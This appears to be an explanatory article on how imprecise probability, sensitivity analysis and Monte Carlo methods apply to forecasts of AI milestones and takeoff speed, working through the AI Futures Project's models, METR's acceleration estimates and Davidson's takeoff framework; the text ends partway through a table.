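# Imprecise probability and robustness methods for forecasting AI under deep uncertainty

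## What is being forecast, and what makes the uncertainty deep?

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory in which a belief can be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Robustness methods test whether a conclusion or plan holds up when its assumptions change. Both suit problems that lack good statistics, such as forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and researchers want to know when AI will reach certain levels of ability and how fast it will improve after that. Their answers about when differ by decades.

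An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a probability for each date. One such milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, such as superintelligence, which means being far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster can expect the coding milestone in 2028 and still expect superintelligence to come long after it. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes stalls until more computing power becomes available.

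### Four milestones

The question about the engineers comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. A company is unlikely to face such a stark choice, so the group's model uses a more exact test. An AI is an Automated Coder if a present-day AI project with no human coders, using 5% of its computing power on the AI, would move as fast as the same project with human coders and no AI.

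A Superhuman AI Researcher also replaces the people who decide what to try. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides coding ability, such a researcher has "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.

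The other two milestones are much broader and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

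Central forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because they concern different milestones. High-level machine intelligence, for example, includes the ability to wire a house, which an Automated Coder does not need.

### Dates as probabilities

A forecaster who names one exact year will probably be wrong, so most timelines give a probability distribution, which spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented one for the arrival of an Automated Coder.

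| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 40% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 80% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2030. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, and runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050. The forecaster therefore gives a 20% chance that the true date lies outside it.

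Real timelines have the same lopsided shape, because there is a limit to how early a future milestone can arrive but no limit to how late. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10% point in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% point in 2085. His median was five years after the 10% point but more than fifty years before the 90% point. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.

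The standard way to use a distribution in a decision is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a training programme for safety researchers finishes at the end of 2030. It is worth 100 if no Automated Coder exists by then and 20 if one does. With the table's even odds, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A shorter course finishes at the end of 2027 and is worth 50 if no Automated Coder exists by then and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the longer programme is the better choice. If the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 were 75% instead of 50%, with the chance for 2027 unchanged, the longer programme's expected value would fall to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40, and the shorter course would be better.

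So the choice depends on one percentage. The arithmetic is the same whether that percentage comes from thousands of past cases or from a hunch, but the oldest distinction in this field concerns that difference in source.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but has a good idea how many will, so pooling the houses removes most of the doubt about total losses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group in this way.

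An Automated Coder will arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so forecasters have no earlier arrivals to count. Forecasts of narrower targets have done better. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe this case in *Forecasting AI Progress* and suggest that most other AI forecasts did worse because there was no metric for progress towards something as broad as high-level machine intelligence, whereas chess had a widely accepted measure of strength.

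Knight accepted, however, that people can assign probabilities to unique events. He observed that people who must decide a single case turn their opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and then treat it as they would any other odds. On his account, to the extent that a case really is isolated, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The first arrival of an Automated Coder is about as isolated as a case can be, so Knight's account gives little reason to abandon single probabilities for it, and anyone who cites him for that purpose needs a better argument.

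One candidate is disagreement. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, wrote for long-range problems such as climate change, where many parties share a decision. They speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to each other;
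2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's current guide to the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts, any one of which is enough to make uncertainty deep. Knight looked at what a person can measure, but this definition also covers disagreement among the parties to a decision. A minister who is confident in one probability still faces deep uncertainty if the other parties are equally confident in different ones. Lempert and colleagues add that the parties to such a dispute will tend to choose probabilities that support the position they already want.

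### Does AI forecasting fit the definition?

The uncertainty is deep partly because forecasters disagree about which model to use. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and, in its original form, extrapolates "time horizon", the length of coding task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presented a rival model with eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He left out time horizon because he considered it too poorly defined to rely on so heavily. His model directly links the share of AI research that machines can automate to computing power and software efficiency. That share approaches 100% without ever reaching it, whereas in the AI Futures Model AI eventually automates all coding.

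Kwa's median for 99% automation still falls in 2032, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took many parameter values from existing timeline models. The right equations are also still in question. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its own model, and its new median for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old one. The project attributes more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

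There is also no quick way to settle them. Lempert and colleagues point out that no definite test can establish the right structure for a model of the long-term future. Weather forecasters can repeatedly compare a model with the next day's weather, but AI forecasting has almost no resolved cases of the kind that matter.

The inputs are just as unsettled. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project writes that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

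Even the current value of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is disputed, although it could in principle be measured. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated it at 2, treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound based on one METR study, and noted that responses in a survey of Anthropic's staff had averaged 4.

The dispute over values affects what to do with a forecast more than the date itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but disagree about what to do, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.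 That finding is only partial evidence about values, because two people with the same values could give opposite answers if they expected different consequences.

AI forecasting therefore meets all three parts of the definition, the first two most clearly. Forecasters still know some things, however. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near future, and a forecaster who ignored them would do worse.

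### Four conditions that share one name

People call a timeline "uncertain" for at least four reasons, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

The width of a distribution measures how far apart the possible outcomes lie on a given view. It can come from ignorance or from well-understood chance, so a wide distribution does not by itself make uncertainty deep. A roulette wheel spreads its probability evenly over every pocket, which is as wide as a distribution over those pockets can be, yet gamblers need not disagree about the odds.

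Uncertainty about a model's inputs is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form the forecaster accepts. Forecasters usually handle it with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input its own distribution, draw one value for each, run the model and record the date, then repeat this many times. The recorded dates make up the forecast, but somebody has to choose the input distributions. Kwa's example has two dates, 2028 and 2049, to which we can attach invented weights. A forecaster who gives 70% to the setting behind the early date gets a 70% chance of arrival by 2030 and a median of 2028. One who gives that setting 30% gets a 30% chance and a median of 2049. Each can publish a single wide distribution, and a reader who sees only one of them will not learn that a judgement about one parameter decided the result.

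Uncertainty about which model is right goes further, because varying a model's inputs cannot show the effect of a factor the modeller left out. In the 1970s economists objected that World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, failed to represent how rising prices make people use scarce resources more sparingly. Trying other values for its existing inputs would not have answered that objection. The AI Futures Model does not separately model a shortage of training data. Lifland allowed for that, and for "unknown model limitations and mistakes", by moving the median by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, a sensible adjustment whose size rests on judgement alone.

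Wrong inputs and a wrong model can also be hard to tell apart after the fact. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model-based forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the parameter values and the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

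A forecaster can handle doubt about model structure by putting weights on whole methods, as easily as on inputs. The AI Futures Project does this when it blends forecasts based on time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue. The mathematics allows such weights, though whether they mean anything is open to question. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, by contrast, count doubt about model structure among the uncertainties that probability cannot treat, along with expert disagreement over probabilities.

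Vagueness in the milestone is a different source of uncertainty, since more facts about AI would not remove it. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud. They cannot name the minute they entered because the mist thickens gradually, although at some point they were clearly inside. Loose wording can have a similar effect. High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour look like nearly the same event, yet the survey's medians for them were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but suspect either the framing or differences in how respondents read the questions.

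The conditions a forecast assumes can be just as unclear. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not decided whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Asking more precise questions helps, but Sarma and colleagues report that people who share both definitions and information still disagree substantially.

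### Wide but precise

Ord advises responding to lasting expert disagreement with a broad distribution, and offers one of Kokotajlo's forecasts as a good example. Kokotajlo gave an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, though it understates how much information the forecast contains.

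The same distribution is much more informative than "no idea". Forethought calculates that it gives a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Anyone could use those figures to price a bet, or in an expected-value calculation like the one above. Someone who truly had no idea would have no grounds for choosing 28% over 20% or 40%.

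A single distribution, however wide, is therefore a precise forecast, because it assigns one exact probability to arrival by any given date. Its width shows how scattered the possible dates are, but not how well the evidence supports the 28%. A forecaster who does not want to commit to one exact percentage has to use more than one distribution. The set of distributions that the forecaster considers admissible is called a credal set.

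## How far do timeline forecasts move when their assumptions change?

A forecaster who replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them has to decide which distributions to include. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or structure change, helps with this choice. It identifies the assumptions that most affect the forecast date, so the forecaster can focus on uncertainty about those.

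One badly wrong input can throw off a timeline forecast even when other inputs are close, as happened with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. The report used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, then forecast when somebody could afford that much. Its median forecast was 2050. In a later retrospective, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and the true figure was nearer 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14 and 200% a year to a factor of 59,000.

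### A model with three inputs

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a model of the Automated Coder's arrival that is small enough to work by hand. It extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady pace. The number of doublings still needed is a logarithm to base 2, which gives:

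months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess of uplift over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these inputs put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

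None of the three inputs is a direct measurement. Kokotajlo's 2 is a compromise between the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey and the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey figure. METR (2026) calls its experimental data an unreliable signal because more and more developers refused to join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. Those who did join were probably those who gained least from AI.

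The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The forecast lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model in the period, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The target comes from the full AI Futures Model, which puts uplift at 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, though the forecasters expect the true value to be a little lower.

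### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others at their central values. All the alternative values here come from the August post.

| Input changed | Central value | New value | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21 |
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Target uplift | 20 | 32 | 25 |

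Present uplift affects the forecast most, and most of its influence comes from the low end of its range. The excess over 1 is 25 times smaller for an uplift of 1.04 than for an uplift of 2, so it must double another 4.6 times to reach the same target. The target matters least, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling.

An error in a level therefore shifts the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the growth rate scales the whole wait. This favors forecasts that extrapolate time horizon, because their growth rate seems more robust than their level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for doubt about how long each task takes a human. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error in the human times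 as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, that would move the forecast by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could distort the doubling time too.

Changing one input at a time misses how the inputs interact. In the three-input model, cutting the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 saves 13 months if present uplift is 1.04, about 6 months if uplift is 2, and 4 months if uplift is 4, because lower uplift leaves more doublings to speed up. Adding the separate savings from an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months would therefore predict a wait of 7 months, while the equation gives 9.

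### Corner cases

Seeing the full range requires changing several inputs at once. The Automated Coder arrives earliest, in about 9 months (around May 2027), with an uplift of 4, a doubling time of 3.5 months and a target of 20. It arrives latest, in 48 months (around August 2030), with an uplift of 1.04, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 32.

These are two corners of a box whose sides are the ranges of the three inputs. Every other point in the box gives a date between these two, because raising any one input always moves the date in the same direction. A higher present uplift shortens the wait, and a longer doubling time or a higher target lengthens it. Many models lack this property. Suppose a company divides its computing power between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Progress is slow if either gets too little, so it is fastest at some split in the middle,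 which a modeller who tried only the two extremes would miss.

The calculation uses only the ends of each range, which don't show how likely any value is. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 9 to 48 months as an 80% interval or its midpoint as a best guess.

The bounds are also only as reliable as the ranges used to compute them. The slow end of the doubling time here is Kokotajlo's median, so the box leaves out the slower half of his distribution. If the slow end were 10 months, an invented figure, the late corner would move from 48 months to 96. All the dates assume that the excess keeps growing exponentially.

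### Sampling, and dividing up the spread

Probabilities for the date require probabilities for the inputs, which Monte Carlo simulation samples from. In a simple version, each input independently takes one of its two extreme values with equal probability. The eight corners of the box are then equally likely, and the Automated Coder arrives within two years in half of them. If the uplift of 1.04 has a weight of 10% instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, the chance of arrival within two years rises from 50% to 90%. Both figures are precise forecasts from the same equation and ranges, and, as with Kwa's two dates, the weights behind them aren't visible in the output.

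Sampling also requires a choice about how the inputs are correlated, which is easier to overlook. Separate coin tosses treat the inputs as independent, but the uplift of 4 and the doubling time of 3.5 months both come from Anthropic's surveys, and someone who trusts the surveys for one will tend to trust them for the other. If high uplift always goes with fast doubling, the results cluster at 9 to 12 months and at 44 to 48 months. If it always goes with slow doubling, they range from 13 to 34 months. The AI Futures Project builds some correlations of this kind into its full model, for example between how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste, but those are also judgements.

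Once there is a distribution of dates, variance-based analysis can divide up its spread among the inputs. The usual measures take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody told the forecaster that input's true value:

first-order index = Var(E[date | input]) / Var(date)

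An input's first-order index measures how much the average forecast date varies across that input's possible values, with the date averaged over all the other inputs. A total-order index also counts the variance that the input creates in combination with others, which changing one input at a time would miss. In the coin-toss example, present uplift alone accounts for 86% of the variance, doubling time for 10% and the target for 1%, and combinations account for the remaining 3%. On those figures, a forecaster with money for one study should use it to measure uplift.

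But the shares, like the dates, depend on the input distributions. Lifland and colleagues also cite a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift to AI research labour as a whole at 1.7. If 1.7 replaces 1.04 as the low value, the share due to uplift drops to 62% and the share due to doubling time rises to 29%. The simple division into shares also assumes that the inputs are independent. An input that contributes little to the overall spread can still strongly affect a particular probability, such as the chance of arrival before a training programme ends.

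### Changing the shape of the curve

Every method so far keeps the equation fixed, but changing the equation can also move a forecast considerably. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. One version of the model extrapolated time horizon along either an exponential curve, where every doubling takes equally long, or a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the other inputs at their medians, the exponential curve gave September 2028 and the superexponential curve gave January 2027.

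The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the superexponential curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the first takes D months, the total is D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10D. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. The present time horizon, which METR had measured, therefore has very little effect on the forecast.

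The superexponential forecast depends little on the starting time horizon. If a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the superexponential curve reaches it in 37 months from a start of 15 minutes. From a start of 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter, it takes 45 months. The exponential curve takes 73 months from the first start and 234 from the second.

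The forecasters accepted some of titotal's corrections but kept the idea of a curve that reaches infinity. They argue that some future AI will outperform humans on tasks of every length, so its time horizon will have no upper limit and the trend must reach infinity at some finite date. Anyone who accepts that premise has a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. But the date depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is, and the premise doesn't determine either. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if each took 15% less, after 30 months. The 10% used in the model was a judgement. The model therefore responded weakly to a quantity that people could measure and strongly to one that the forecasters had to guess, so new measurements could do little to correct it.

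The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, still allows a superexponential curve, and its forecasts are still sensitive to that choice. METR's example of a single parameter that moves the date from 2028 to 2049 concerns this choice. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect in his own test. His settings put the Automated Coder in 2029, and changing only the trend to a purely exponential one moved it to 2034. When he also made a modest change to the growth rate, using the faster doubling time of recent years (about four months), the exponential trend gave 2030, a year later than his original forecast.

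The AI Futures Project also traced why its new model forecast later dates than its old one. With median inputs and a superexponential curve, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a bug had inflated the speed-up further. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out. The other two came from new parameter values and slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Roughly three of the five years were therefore due to changes in the model's structure, which sampling from the old model's inputs could not have revealed.

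Data can sometimes help to choose between curves. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. But such a test measures only how well a curve predicts the next stretch of data, and a steady trend and an accelerating one can stay close for a while before their forecasts differ by years. The test also compares only the curves that researchers thought to include.

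### Three ways to the same date

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizon alone. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The full model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software, and it has to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that in three ways:

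- **Time horizon.** They extrapolate the trend to a horizon that they judge long enough for an Automated Coder.
- **Coding uplift.** They set the model to reproduce today's uplift and its doubling time, then read off the level at which AIs alone could do all the coding.
- **Revenue.** They extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue as capability rises, up to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

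Each author chooses weights for the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions in those proportions. The authors give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would bring than its revenue or time horizon.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement justifies less added confidence if the methods share errors. Averaging three equally uncertain estimates cuts the variance by two thirds if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

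All three methods run through the same model, with the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up AI research, and the same person picks the inputs for each. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Two of the methods also depend heavily on Anthropic. The uplift figures come largely from its staff, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, traces the recent acceleration in AI revenue to the company as well. Time horizon comes closest to being separate evidence, since METR measures it on a fixed set of tasks. The agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence for their forecasts, but much weaker evidence than agreement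 between three independent forecasts would be.

Forecasts also differ more between users than between methods. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead each used the same model with their own inputs and later adjustments. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively.

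### Eleven months of revisions

These August dates were already much earlier than the ones the group had started with. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give the reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had published a new version of its time horizon measurements, and newly tested models had kept to the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

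Only some of the revision of about a year and a half comes from measurement. Cutting the required horizon to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate if growth is exponential. That cut accounts for a large part of the revision, and it was based on one person's impression of one model. The impression may well have been right, but a different forecaster could have looked at the same data and left the requirement unchanged.

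The forecasts moved further in the update of 10 November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the change is larger than it appears from the headline dates.

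### What the November forecast rests on

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

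METR's published evidence is a useful example of sensitivity analysis. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The confidence interval covers noise in the data under one method of analysis, but not uncertainty about which method to use. That uncertainty matters most at the low end, where 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

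Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speed-up that is due to AI, and put it at 1.7. This is roughly what follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same share turns METR's 1.3 into 1.2 and its 3 into 2.4. If AI accounted for only half of the doubling, its contribution would be 1.4. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives a reason to take a lower share seriously. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli thinks that the computing power used for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration.

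The group then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the levels of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
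| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close, but most of the methods again draw on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of them. For the earliest forecast, in the last row, the group ran the existing model many times with its input distributions unchanged and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Even on Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed-up, so the forecast is based on a small and unusual set of runs. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the set of runs changed and the dates moved later.

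A filter like this treats the estimate of 1.7 as if it were known. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that 4% of runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and the other 96% have one of 1.2, and that METR's findings would be ten times as likely if the true figure were 1.7. The fast runs should then go from 4% of the weight to 29%, but the filter gives them all of it. The model's low odds for what METR found may be a reason to discount its original 4%, but they are equally a reason to trust the surviving runs less, since those come from the same model. The simple extrapolations in the other rows avoid this problem, and the case for 2027 is stronger where it rests on them.

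Another assumption links the pace of AI progress to the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more. Progress comes from computing power as well as software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast as before. Better software, in turn, depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

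The squaring step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. With equal weights, a 2.5-fold speed-up in software requires a labour uplift of 2.5^(1/0.5), or about 6. A labour weight of 0.7 would reduce the required uplift to under 4, and a weight of 0.3 would raise it to 21. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the 4 it then observed. Redwood Research objects that an uplift of 40 would do much more than double progress. If Anthropic's conversion is right, an uplift of 12 cannot by itself explain what METR found.

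Cotra's figure is also hard to reconcile with the August inputs. If present uplift is 10 and the three-input model's doubling time and target are unchanged, the Automated Coder is only about five months away. But going from 2 in August to 10 in November would take more than two doublings in under three months. Either Kokotajlo's 2 was much too low, uplift has been doubling far faster than once every five months, or 10 is too high.

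Other evidence from inside the companies points the other way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with the length of task that AI completes in OpenAI's own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long. If that ratio were constant, the difference would be about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the horizon grows more slowly in real work and the delay keeps getting longer.

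Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can rerun the most important part of the analysis with other assumptions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it.

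## Why do estimates of takeoff speed depend so heavily on a few inputs?

Once AI can do AI research, fairly small changes in a few inputs determine whether progress speeds up by itself. Better AI does more research, which improves the software, which in turn makes AI better. ("Software" here covers everything except hardware, including training data and ways of running a finished model.) If each improvement takes less time than the last, this feedback loop speeds up. If each takes longer, the loop slows down, and AI keeps improving quickly only if somebody keeps adding chips.

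Tom Davidson built an early model of this loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. The median time in his simulation was three years, which implies that effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year.

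The factor of 10,000 could have been too high or too low. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the scaling rules of the time suggested that this could mean a gap as small as tenfold. At 22-fold growth a year, AI would cross a tenfold gap in nine months. But the gap could also be very wide, because people have often automated a large share of some kind of work with methods that didn't help with the rest.

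Davidson estimated a 25% chance that takeoff would take less than a year. When he assumed that training AI to do everything would take a median of 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of 10^36, the chance rose to 40%. When he kept the higher figure but counted only tasks in AI research, the chance fell to 10%.

### Ten doublings

Davidson's later work starts from the point where AI has taken over all AI research. The key quantity is then r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research done so far quadruples software efficiency.

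The simplest case has fixed hardware and no loss from adding more researchers in parallel. Research effort is proportional to the level of software, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Two things then happen with every doubling of efficiency:

- The next doubling needs more research. Cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
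- The workforce is twice as large, so it gets through any given amount of research in half the time.

Dividing the first factor by the second gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel. If the first doubling takes a time T, the totals are as follows.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
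|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25T | 164T |
| 1 | 1 | 10T | 20T |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3T | 8.3T |
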